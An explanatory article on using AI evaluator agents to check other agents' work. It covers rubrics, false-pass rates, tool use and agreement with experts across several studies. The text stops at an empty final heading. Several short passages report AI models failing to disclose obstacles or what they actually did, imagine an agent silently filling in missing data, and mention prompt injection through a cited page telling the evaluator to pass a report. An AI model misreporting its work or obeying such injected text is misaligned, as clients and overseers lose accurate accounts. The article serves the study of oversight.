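# Using one AI agent to check another's work, and the limits of agent-based auditing

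## What does it mean for one AI agent to check another's work?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses software tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a code interpreter. Firms use agents to write reports, build financial models, fix software and answer customers. Agents produce this work faster than people can read it, so some firms have a second agent check it before it goes to a client.

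A research firm that sells market reports might use a *producer agent* to search for sources, collect figures in a spreadsheet, write the text and export a PDF. An *evaluator agent* then checks the PDF against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The rubric might require that each market-size figure has a citation, that the cited page contains the figure, and that the report answers every question in the client's brief. The evaluator's decision is its *verdict*. A report that passes goes to the client, perhaps before anyone at the firm has read it, while one that fails goes back to the producer agent or on to a member of staff. The same arrangement works for any *deliverable*, or piece of work for a client, such as a spreadsheet, a presentation or a reply to a complaint.

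This firm is imaginary, but the arrangement is already in use. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Every's writing tool Spiral scores each draft against a rubric of house editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only drafts that meet it.

### Rules, judges and agents

The simplest checker is a fixed rule, written in ordinary code with no language model. A rule can add up the columns of a table, test whether every link opens, or look up a cited regulation in a list of repealed ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such checks as fast, cheap, objective and easy to debug. Their main drawback is that they reject valid work in forms the programmer did not foresee.

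An *LLM judge* is a language model that receives the deliverable and the rubric as text and returns a verdict. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work under review, C is the material that comes with it (the rubric, a model answer, perhaps part of a log) and ŷ is the verdict. An LLM judge can use only x, C and what it retained from its training. It can therefore detect that a report's conclusion does not follow from its figures, but not that the figures differ from those in the source, unless someone includes the source.

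*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) compares a rule with four LLM judges at catching answers that cite an internet standard after a newer one has replaced it. The rule looks up each cited standard in a record of which standard replaced which. With a correct record, the rule caught all 48 outdated citations and the judges caught nearly all of them. The researchers then deleted half the replacements, so that the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The rule caught none of those 24. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17 when given only the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. When the researchers added the faulty record to the prompt, Gemini caught 1 and Claude caught 9. On these documents, at least, a judge could find errors that the rule missed, but it lost much of that advantage when given the rule's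 data.

An evaluator agent gathers evidence about the work it is checking. It may open the spreadsheet behind a chart, rerun a calculation or fetch a cited page. It records what it finds, then either chooses another check or gives its verdict. You et al. count an evaluator as an agent only if at least one step obtains evidence, tests a specific point or reconsiders a judgement in the light of another check's findings, and the result feeds into the verdict. By this definition, a system that asks the same model for an overall score five times and averages the results is not an agent.

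The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) checks that an exported PDF exists, opens it and compares its contents with the source. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends its conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked. A judge that reads only the conversation can't tell whether this is true, but an evaluator agent can query the database to see whether the reservation exists. It can also run a script to add up totals, which costs less than having a model do the arithmetic.

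Early automatic metrics compared an output's wording with a reference text. Then Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Agents were harder to judge because, as You and colleagues argued in the first version of their survey, an LLM judge could rate how correct their work looked without verifying any of it. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, gave the judge its own tools and tested it on DevAI, a set of 55 software tasks. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, reviewed the work that followed and concluded that such judges can complement human oversight but not replace it. Products arrived in 2026. In March Microsoft added a review step, Critique, to its Researcher agent (gauravanand,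 *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, 2026). According to Microsoft, GPT writes the report and Claude then reviews it. In May Anthropic opened its Outcomes feature to developers. It gives a separate grader the rubric and the finished file, but not the writer's reasoning.

Critique's reviewer produces an improved report, whereas the Outcomes grader returns a verdict. The 2023 evidence concerned which of two chatbot answers people preferred, which is a different question from whether a report is fit to send to a client.

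### Preference, score, or pass and fail

A verdict can be a preference between two outputs, a score for one output, or a pass or fail on each criterion of the rubric.

There is a good case for preferences. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends comparison, classification or scoring against specific criteria, on the ground that language models are better at discriminating between options than at open-ended generation. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the advantage with 350,000 judgments of AI systems' answers. A single judge's scores can separate the systems only up to a ceiling of

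σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance that comes from real differences between the systems and σ_sj² is the variance that comes from judges favouring different systems. A value of 1 would mean perfectly reliable scores. More test questions do nothing to shrink σ_sj², so they cannot lift the ceiling. For scores from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions, Anand put it between 0.60 and 0.80, depending on which judges counted. When the judges chose between two outputs instead, it rose to 0.986.

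Preferences have their own faults, though. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Zheng and colleagues had already proposed asking twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that appeal to judges without improving the answer. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for scores. Judges also pick winners when there may be none. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models gave two sets of answers average scores less than 0.4 points apart on a 10-point scale, a gap that chance could explain, but they still picked winners when they had to choose.

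A firm deciding whether to release a single report needs to know whether that report is good enough. A preference only ranks it against another report, and both may contain the same wrong figure.

A score at least concerns the report itself, but it needs a cut-off, and someone has to justify why a report that scores 4 goes out and one that scores 3 does not. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues from a practitioner's perspective that raters disagree about what separates neighbouring points on such scales and often choose the middle to avoid a hard decision. An overall score also lets strengths offset faults, so a report with excellent prose and a wrong headline number can still pass.

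Grading each criterion pass or fail is the best way to decide whether to release a report. The firm has to write down what would stop a report from going out, and staff can see which requirement a rejected report missed. The criteria have to be concrete. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for its grader, recommends "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". The firm can then require a pass on every criterion, or only on those that matter most. Pass-or-fail grades don't show how far a report fell short. A market estimate that is 1% out and one that is ten times too large both fail, unless the rubric sets a tolerance.

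Preferences and scores still have their uses inside the firm, for choosing between two candidate producer agents or for following quality over a year.

### How an evaluator can be wrong

A *false pass* is a defective deliverable that the evaluator accepts, and a *false fail* is a sound deliverable that it rejects. A false pass harms the client, while a false fail wastes the firm's time.

Two rates describe how often these errors happen. *Sensitivity*, written s, is the share of sound deliverables that the evaluator passes. The *false-pass rate*, written α, is the share of defective deliverables that it passes. A good evaluator has s close to 1 and α close to 0. (Some authors treat the defect as the thing to detect, and for them "sensitivity" means the share of defects caught, which here is 1 − α.)

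Suppose the research firm produces 1,000 reports a month, and 100 of them contain a material error, meaning one serious enough to mislead the client. Its evaluator passes 95% of the sound reports and 20% of the defective ones. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reports | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Reports with a material error | 20 | 80 | 100 |
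| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The evaluator stops 80 of the 100 defective reports. The share of released reports with a material error falls from 10% to 2.3% (20 of 875). The evaluator also wrongly rejects 45 reports, 36% of all its rejections.

*Agreement*, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict, is much less helpful. The evaluator's verdict matches the truth on 855 + 80 = 935 reports, or 93.5%, but a checker that passed every report without reading it would score 90%.

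Real tests have the same problem. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tested language models as checkers of requirements, a model that flagged nothing would have been 74% accurate. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges on 1,000 samples, 83 of which contained violations. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy missed 20. Flagging nothing would have been more accurate than either judge, at 91.7%. Collot and colleagues recommend using the average of s and 1 − α instead of accuracy. By that measure, the invented evaluator scores 0.875 and the checker that passes everything scores 0.5.

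α may also be higher than 20%. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on school pupils' faulty Python programs. Most of the models passed more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false-pass rate was above 75%. An evaluator with s = 0.96 and α = 0.75 would pass 75 of the firm's 100 defective reports, and its agreement with the truth would be 88.9%, lower than if it passed every report. Those models date from 2025 or earlier and worked without tools on one narrow task, so 75% should not be taken as an estimate for a current evaluator agent. But a firm that has not measured α has no grounds for assuming it is 20%.

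Nor does the share of reports that pass reveal how many are sound. If d is the share of defective reports, the evaluator passes

s(1 − d) + αd

of the total, which here is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.875, while the true share of sound reports is 0.90. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces the bias in published pass rates to the same two error rates. The formula also shows what happens if the producer agent gets worse. Should d double to 0.2, the evaluator would pass 800 reports, 40 of them defective, although s and α had not moved.

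### The evaluator, the rubric and the firm

Whether one can trust an evaluator is really several questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

An audit can check whether the evaluator applies the rubric correctly. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had a writer agent draft a brief on electric-car charging. The rubric required a charging company's net profit or loss, with a citation to its annual or quarterly filing. The writer cited a page on the US securities regulator's website. The grader, applying the rubric exactly as written, rejected the citation because the page was a press release that the company had filed as an exhibit.

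The rubric itself may be wrong. If it had covered only the company's finances, the grader could have passed the press release without making a mistake. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its LLM judge used a rubric with headings for intent, brand voice and personalization, but none for the state of the customer's cart. Across 220 conversations, the judge's notes described a cart or order-confirmation fault 114 times, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice. The release gate didn't use the scores anyway, and in one batch of 100 conversations it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

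The 20 false passes in the invented example could also have either cause. The evaluator may have misapplied a criterion in some reports, in which case a better evaluator would help. If no criterion covers the error, as may be true in other reports, the firm has to change the rubric.

The firm is responsible to a client who acts on one of those 20 reports because it sold the report, and it would be just as responsible if the false-pass rate were 1%. The firm therefore needs a *human owner*, a named person responsible for the rubric, the cases that the evaluator refers to people, and the release of the work.

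## How does an evaluator agent examine work, and do its tools help?

An LLM judge reaches its verdict in a single step, ŷ = J(x, C). An evaluator agent works in a loop, which You and colleagues write as

a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

ŷ = g(s_T)

Here s_t is the evaluator's state at turn t, which starts as the deliverable and the rubric. The policy π uses the state to choose the next check, a_t. Ω carries out the check and returns an observation o_t, such as the contents of a file, and u adds the observation to the state. After T turns, g converts the state into a verdict.

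The definition doesn't specify how much freedom the evaluator has. A firm can prescribe every check in advance, have the evaluator write a plan after reading the report, or let it choose each check based on the previous result. The firm can also fix the number of turns or let the evaluator decide.

### One report, check by check

Suppose the research firm's producer agent has written that heat pump sales in Poland "grew 18% in 2025, to €1.38 billion", citing a trade association. (The figures are invented.) The evaluator has the PDF, the rubric, the producer agent's spreadsheet and a web browser.

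| Turn | Check | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split the sentence into claims | Sales were €1.38 billion; growth was 18%; the cited page supports the sales figure | Three claims to verify |
| 2 | Open the spreadsheet | €1.20 billion for 2024, €1.38 billion for 2025 | The sales figure matches the spreadsheet |
| 3 | Recompute the growth | 1.38 / 1.20 − 1 = 0.15 | Growth should be 15% |
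| 4 | Open the cited page | It gives €1.38 billion as a forecast, dated March 2025 | The page does not support a claim about actual sales |
| 5 | Look for the actual figure on the association's site | €1.31 billion, published in February 2026 | Sales are overstated; growth was about 9% |

The evaluator then fails the report on two criteria, calculation and citation, and attaches its findings. The producer agent had apparently misreported a rise of €0.18 billion as a rise of 18%.

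An LLM judge with only the PDF would have found little to object to, because the sentence is plausible and doesn't contradict anything else on the page. If the report had also included the 2024 figure, the judge could have done the division itself.

If the evaluator had stopped after turn 2, it would have been worse off than with no spreadsheet, because it would have recorded that the sales figure matched its source when that "source" was a file the producer agent had filled in. Only the association's own pages could show whether the number was right. The evaluator chose the check in turn 5 because the cited page turned out to be a forecast, so no fixed list of checks would have included it.

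### Planning, tools, memory and several evaluators

A report may contain hundreds of claims, so the evaluator needs a plan for what to check and how. DREAM, one of the systems reviewed by You and colleagues, derives fact checks and validation questions for a research report before judging it. But the plan may cover the wrong claims. An evaluator might confirm twenty minor citations and never open the spreadsheet behind the headline number, yet its verdict would still look well supported. The firm can spot this only if the evaluator lists what it did not check.

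In the tool-using judges that You and colleagues examined, the most common tools were code execution and search. Some judges call a tool only when the evidence looks weak, which saves money but means they may not check a false statement that is made confidently. Searches can return poor sources, and the evaluator can misread a good one. Tools also expose the evaluator to prompt injection. For example, a cited web page could contain text telling it to pass the report. An evaluator that can edit files could also change the work it is checking, so it should normally have read-only access.

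Memory carries findings from one check to the next. Without it, the evaluator in the example couldn't have recomputed the growth from the two figures it had just read. But if it had read the wrong column, memory would have carried the mistake into every later step. Most of the systems in the survey keep notes only within a single evaluation. A few store lessons from past cases. If a firm with several clients used one of these, one client's confidential figures or preferred standards could end up in the review of another client's report.

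Firms can also divide the work among several evaluators. One evaluator can extract the claims for another to check, or several can check different criteria and a final evaluator can combine their results. If the extractor misses a claim, the later evaluators won't check it. Some systems have evaluators discuss a case before they decide, which can expose a bad argument but can also persuade the only evaluator that found an error to drop its objection. A panel can cancel out its members' individual biases, but not if they err on the same cases.

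### Evidence outside the deliverable

Some faults can't be seen in the finished text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, calls these "known obstacles" (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

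An earlier model had a related fault. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release partly because the model did not always accurately disclose what it had and had not done.

At the research firm, for example, a client's sales file might fail to open. The producer agent then estimates the missing quarter from the other three and reports the result without mentioning the gap. The text is fluent and the totals add up, so nothing in the report would alert an LLM judge to the problem. An evaluator agent could compare the files named in the client's brief with those in the working folder, or find the failed attempt to open the file in the log of the producer agent's actions.

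An evaluator agent can check the steps a writer agent took only if the firm gives it access to them. Withholding the writer's reasoning, as Anthropic's Outcomes does, prevents the writer from persuading the evaluator. A firm can withhold the reasoning and still supply the log of tool calls, which would show an error message if a file failed to open.

### The DevAI experiment

In 2024 Zhuge and colleagues had three coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands), all running on GPT-4o, attempt the 55 DevAI tasks, which have 365 requirements in total. One task required images with the word "FUTURE" hidden in them, at 1080p resolution and saved in a particular folder. The researchers then compared the verdicts of an evaluator agent and an LLM judge with those of three human experts, all members of the research team. The experts spent 58 hours grading the results separately and another 28.5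 hours settling their disagreements.

The evaluator agent agreed with the experts' consensus on about 90% of requirements, and an LLM judge agreed on about 70%. Before their discussion, individual experts had agreed with the eventual consensus 85% to 89% of the time on average, depending on the coding agent. A majority vote of the three experts matched it at least 94% of the time.

Agreement with the experts is an incomplete measure here. The experts found that OpenHands had met 43% of its requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 57% of the time. Without a log of the coding agent's steps, the LLM judge agreed with them 60% of the time. The published percentages are enough to calculate the rates of false passes and false fails for OpenHands. The agreement rate gives the total number of errors, and the share of requirements each judge passed shows how far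 false fails outnumbered false passes. The results below count individual requirements rather than whole deliverables.

| Evaluator | Agreement | Sensitivity (s) | False-pass rate (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no log | 60% | 17% | 7% |
| LLM judge, with log | 71% | 66% | 26% |
| Evaluator agent, no log | 90% | 89% | 8% |
| Evaluator agent, with log | 90% | 89% | 9% |

The LLM judge rejected most of the sound work when it did not have the coding agent's log. It accepted far more when it had the log, including a quarter of the requirements that OpenHands had not met, perhaps because the log contains the coding agent's own claims of success. The evaluator agent, which could inspect the files, gave almost the same verdicts with or without the log.

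The evaluator agent took about two hours and cost $30.58 in model fees. The experts took 86.5 hours, which the researchers priced at $15 an hour, or $1,297.50. On those figures, the agent saved 97.7% of the time and 97.6% of the cost. Few experts work for $15 an hour, so the real cost saving would have been larger. The LLM judge cost slightly less than the agent, at $29.63, and finished in 11 minutes.

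Zhuge and colleagues also added the agent's components one at a time while it graded OpenHands. When the agent could only judge whether a requirement was met, it agreed with the experts 65% of the time. Adding a map of the project's files raised agreement to 76%, letting the agent read the files raised it to 82%, and locating the file that each requirement referred to raised it to 90%. Code search then lowered agreement to 86%, so the researchers removed it. Planning and memory didn't help either, and agreement ended at 88%. The researchers suspected that memory let earlier judgements influence later ones. The projects were also small, with only hundreds of lines of code, so there was little to search or plan for. A 200-page report with forty source files might need search and planning, and current models may use them better than GPT-4o did.

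### Later tests

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on tools because it tested the same models with and without them. The benchmark contains 516 attempts by AI agents at 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed each attempt to its final state so an evaluator with tools could inspect the slide or table itself. Without tools, the model had to judge from the record of the attempt.

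Shi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of passed work that is sound. If p is that share, then

F1 = 2ps / (p + s)

When half the work is sound, an evaluator that passes everything scores 67 out of 100, so the scores below are less impressive than they may look.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek V3.2, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |
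| Presentations | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Word documents | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| In-depth web research | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |

Tools added about 13 points overall for both models. They helped most with presentations, where a record of clicks gives a poor idea of the resulting slide. They helped least with databases, possibly because the commands in the record already show most of what changed. Allowing more turns also raised scores, especially when the limit had been low. More reasoning improved scores less reliably. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

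The researchers chose tasks whose outcome an evaluator could verify by looking, which favours evaluators with tools. A stronger model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, ahead of GPT-5 mini with tools but behind DeepSeek.

You et al. reached a less favourable result. They compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning models on three benchmarks and found that the agents were not uniformly better. On RM-Bench, one agentic judge, TIR-Judge, scored 83.7%, the other four scored between 50% and 67%, and the ordinary models scored between 70% and 74%. On JudgeBench, the best ordinary model scored 67.7%, TIR-Judge scored 66.7%, and two of the other agents scored below 50%.

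This is weak evidence against tools. The models were small, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they differed from one judge to the next, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the model. In the benchmarks, a judge also chooses between two fixed answers. It can run code to help with a maths problem, but it has no files to open or database to query. You and colleagues noted in the first version of their survey that TIR-Judge's developers trained it to decide when and how to use tools. That training may help explain why it did best, since access to a tool does not teach a model when to use it.

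*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLM judges that had no tools of their own. Each judge was given a user's request, a list of software tools and another model's plan for calling them. The judges scored the choice of tools, the inputs, the order of the calls and whether the plan covered the whole request. The researchers compared those scores with the output of a program that had the correct plan. They also made some requests vaguer to test the judges on harder cases.

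The researchers report that all six judges converged on scores of 77–82% on the hard cases when they didn't have the correct plan to refer to. Individual scores ranged from 69% to 85%, depending on which model had written the plan. The choice of judge mattered much less. The judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4, but for any one plan-writer, the best and worst were never more than 4.3 points apart. Extra reasoning changed the score of the one judge tested by at most 0.3 points. Combining all six judges gave 79.5%, no better than the best judge alone.

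Judges earned partial credit for near misses, so these percentages are not quite accuracy. The program matched a human annotator on only 92.7% of the scores in a sample of hard cases. The prompt also told judges to give full marks by default, which caused part of the ceiling for the weakest plan-writers. Still, if a larger model barely helps, they probably lacked information. Verma and colleagues did not let the judges run the calls, so the test does not measure how much of the gap tools would close.

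More information can also make judges worse. Showing them the correct plan lowered the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9 points and that of GPT-5.4 by 1.5. These judges marked down plans that would have worked but put the steps in a different order. In a control test on hard cases, Gemini lost 5.7 points whether it saw the correct plan or a plan for an entirely different task. Shah and colleagues' judges had likewise deferred to a faulty record of internet standards. An evaluator agent that fetches a document can make the same mistake, for instance by rejecting a sound market estimate because the first website it found gives a different number.

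An elaborate evaluator may add little if the record already shows the outcome. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers 931 attempts at phone tasks, for which the judges had access to screenshots, screen contents and logged actions. None of six judging methods was best with every model. The researchers' own simple judge matched or beat purpose-built methods, with accuracy of up to 90.9%.

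### When tools are worth using

The research firm can ask where the evidence for each criterion in its rubric is. An LLM judge can check whether the conclusion follows from the figures, or whether the report answers every question in the brief, because it needs only the PDF and the brief. In DevAI, an LLM judge took less than a tenth of the time an evaluator agent took, though this matters more for a reply to a waiting customer than for a report due on Friday. To check whether a figure matches its source, a total is correct or every client file was used, the evaluator needs tools and access to material outside the PDF.

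The evaluator will sometimes be unable to access the source of a claim, for example when a cited study is behind a paywall or the client supplied a figure by phone. It should then mark the claim as unchecked and send it to a person as an *exception*, meaning a case that the evaluator cannot settle or that a rule reserves for human review. If the firm forces it to choose between pass and fail, it will have to guess, and its guess will look the same as a verdict based on evidence. For the same reason, You and colleagues recommend publishing how many cases an evaluator decided alongside its accuracy on them.

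Tools help much less with matters of judgement. An evaluator can confirm that a forecast assumes 12% annual growth and that the arithmetic is right, but if it searches for whether 12% is reasonable, it will mostly find other people's forecasts. Most requirements in DevAI and AJ-Bench can be confirmed by looking, whereas experts would argue about many of the requirements for a professional report. A good score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often an evaluator would agree with an experienced analyst.

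## How closely do AI verdicts match experts' verdicts on professional work?

Evaluator agents match experts most closely when the rubric states exactly what a deliverable must contain. They match less closely when judging whether a client would accept the work, but experts also agree with one another less on that question. An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows what was judged, who the human graders were and what rubric they used.

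### Criteria with a stated answer

The best result so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 professional tasks, such as ranking council buildings for rooftop solar panels from maps and elevation data. For each task, a professional with at least five years' experience spent three to eight hours gathering files, solving the task and writing a rubric. The rubrics average 71 criteria, each stating a value, tolerance or feature the deliverable must have.

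The evaluator agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It can view a deliverable's pages as images, run code and read spreadsheet formulas. It passes or fails each criterion separately. It has no web access and does not receive the files the producer agent worked from, because the rubric already contains the answers.

For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently graded one AI-made deliverable without knowing which model had made it. The evaluator's verdicts matched theirs on 96.2% of criteria, while the experts matched one another on 99.8%. About 70% of criteria passed, so two graders would often have agreed by luck. *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, corrects for this:

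κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means agreement is perfect. In this study p_e was 57.6%, so κ = (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.91.

The evaluator passed 97.9% of the criteria that most of the experts judged a deliverable to have met, and 7.1% of those that most judged it to have missed. It gave some false passes by crediting an alternative value when the deliverable's actual answer was different. Many false fails occurred because it required exact wording or structure where the experts accepted an equivalent.

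In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn from experience, the evaluator agent gave the same label as human annotators on 96.86% of 732 rubric items.

These results are a good reason to delegate checks of this kind, but a market research firm seldom has such a rubric. It can require a citation for every figure, but until someone has looked up Polish heat pump sales, it can't specify that the figure must be €1.31 billion. Its evaluator has to find the right value as well as check that the report contains it, and the MKA study did not test that.

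The firm also releases whole reports, not individual criteria. Suppose that a report meets all 71 criteria and that the evaluator wrongly fails 2.1% of met criteria, independently of one another. The chance that the report passes every criterion is

0.979⁷¹ ≈ 0.22

so the evaluator would reject 78% of flawless reports. The real figure may be better, because errors probably cluster in certain reports and because Singh and colleagues had removed some redundant passing checks from the study. They do not publish the share of deliverables that pass everything, partly because one grading error is enough to change it.

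A short list of release criteria avoids most of this problem. If the firm requires a pass on only five criteria, about 90% of flawless reports get through (0.979⁵). A report that misses one of the five has about a 6.5% chance of getting through (0.071 × 0.979⁴). But errors on other criteria no longer stop a report, so the firm has to choose the five well.

### Whole deliverables

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts a much more open question. Graders from 44 occupations compared an AI deliverable with a professional's deliverable for the same task, then chose the better one or called a tie. They could consider style, formatting and relevance as well as correctness, and a comparison took more than an hour on average.

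OpenAI, which ran the study, also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. For each comparison, agreement is

1 − |H − A|

where H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's. A verdict is 1 if the AI deliverable is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%, which makes 65.7% less impressive than it may sound.

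Singh and colleagues used the same formula for MKA, so the calculation doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Experts agreed with each other almost perfectly when a rubric gave the answer, and far less when they had to judge a whole deliverable. The AI evaluator's agreement with experts was 3.6 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other in MKA, and the AI grader's was 5.1 points lower in GDPval. Most of the drop from 96% to 66% therefore also appears in the experts' agreement with each other. The two AI graders also ran on different models, released about a year apart, so the studies can't show how much of the remaining drop is due to the different questions the graders had to answer.

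On average, the GDPval grader could fairly be called nearly as good as a second expert, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts. It agreed with experts less on work by capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access and its trouble with audio. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which used AI-generated rubrics, found that automated scores agreed with human ones about as well as human graders agreed with each other.

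An AI judge that agrees well with experts on a rating scale may agree less well on a pass-or-fail decision, such as whether a firm should release a report. In *RECITE* (2026), ten domain experts and a GPT-4o judge rated revised eligibility criteria. On a scale from 0 to 4, with partial credit for near misses, the judge's κ with the experts was 0.694, within the range of 0.531 to 0.823 that the experts achieved with one another. When the only choice was acceptable or unacceptable, κ fell to 0.292, though that estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.286.

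How closely an AI judge matches experts may also depend on who wrote the work. *BenGER* (2026) tested LLM judges on answers to German legal problems. On average, the judge's marks were within 0.01 points of those from reviewers who did not know who had written the answers. The paper also applied a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human marker, with a pass mark of 0.5. Against the marks of a single expert, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on answers written by people and 0.00 on answers written by AI. The sample of reviewers was small, so neither score is precise. Still, the research firm's evaluator checks only AI-written reports, so testing it on reports by the firm's analysts could make it look better than it is.

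### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, runs it with Scale Labs. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work for the same brief. According to Scale Labs, they decide whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Each project has three evaluators, and the majority decides.

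*Remote Labor Index* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Almost all the AI work at that time was unacceptable, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree on about 94% of them (0.03² + 0.97²). The figure therefore doesn't establish that people agree on which projects are good enough. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables became more complex.

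In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers results for newer models and an experiment in replacing the human evaluators. For the experiment, the Center's researchers built an evaluator agent on a frontier model. The agent opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the client would accept the AI's work.

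The researchers calibrated the agent on work by four older models (Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6). People had accepted 3.3% of that work, so the researchers adjusted a single threshold until the agent accepted about the same share. They then used the agent with that threshold to evaluate two newer models.

| Producer model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the agent | Minimum share of the agent's acceptances that people rejected |
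|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Even if the agent had accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, it would still have accepted another 11.65% of projects that people rejected, which is 65% of everything it accepted. If it rejected some of the projects that people accepted, the share would be higher.

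The same reasoning gives bounds on the false-pass rate. For the earlier models, it was at most about 3%, because the agent accepted only about 3% of projects. For GPT-5.5 it was at least 11.65 / 93.75, or about 12%, and for Opus 4.8 at least 11%. The invented example of a firm with 1,000 reports assumed that this rate, α, would stay the same if the producer agent changed. In this experiment, it was several times as high for the newer models, even though they did better work.

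At other reasonable thresholds, the agent still overestimated GPT-5.5 by a factor of about 3 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5.

The Center's explanation is that the evaluator has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. To inspect a project properly, it has to operate professional software, which agents do badly. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file and examining the geometry.

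This is plausible, but the Center illustrates it with one project and doesn't test it separately. The newer models also worked with a critic agent that reviewed each deliverable and sent it back for revision. That process may have left only the faults that an AI evaluator can't detect.

The agent's ranking of the models did closely match the human one, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. It placed both newer models well above the rest. The Center concluded that such an agent is useful for tracking relative progress, but that human judges are still needed to measure how much work a client would accept.

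The research firm should not apply these figures directly to its own reports, because a citation is easier to check than a 3D model and more than 90% of the newer models' projects were unacceptable. If only 10% of the firm's reports were defective, 1,000 reports would include 100 defective ones, and an evaluator with a false-pass rate of 12% would pass 12 of them, fewer than the 20 in the invented example. The firm also should not assume that a threshold set on last year's producer agent will work on this year's.

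### A perfect ranking and the wrong decision

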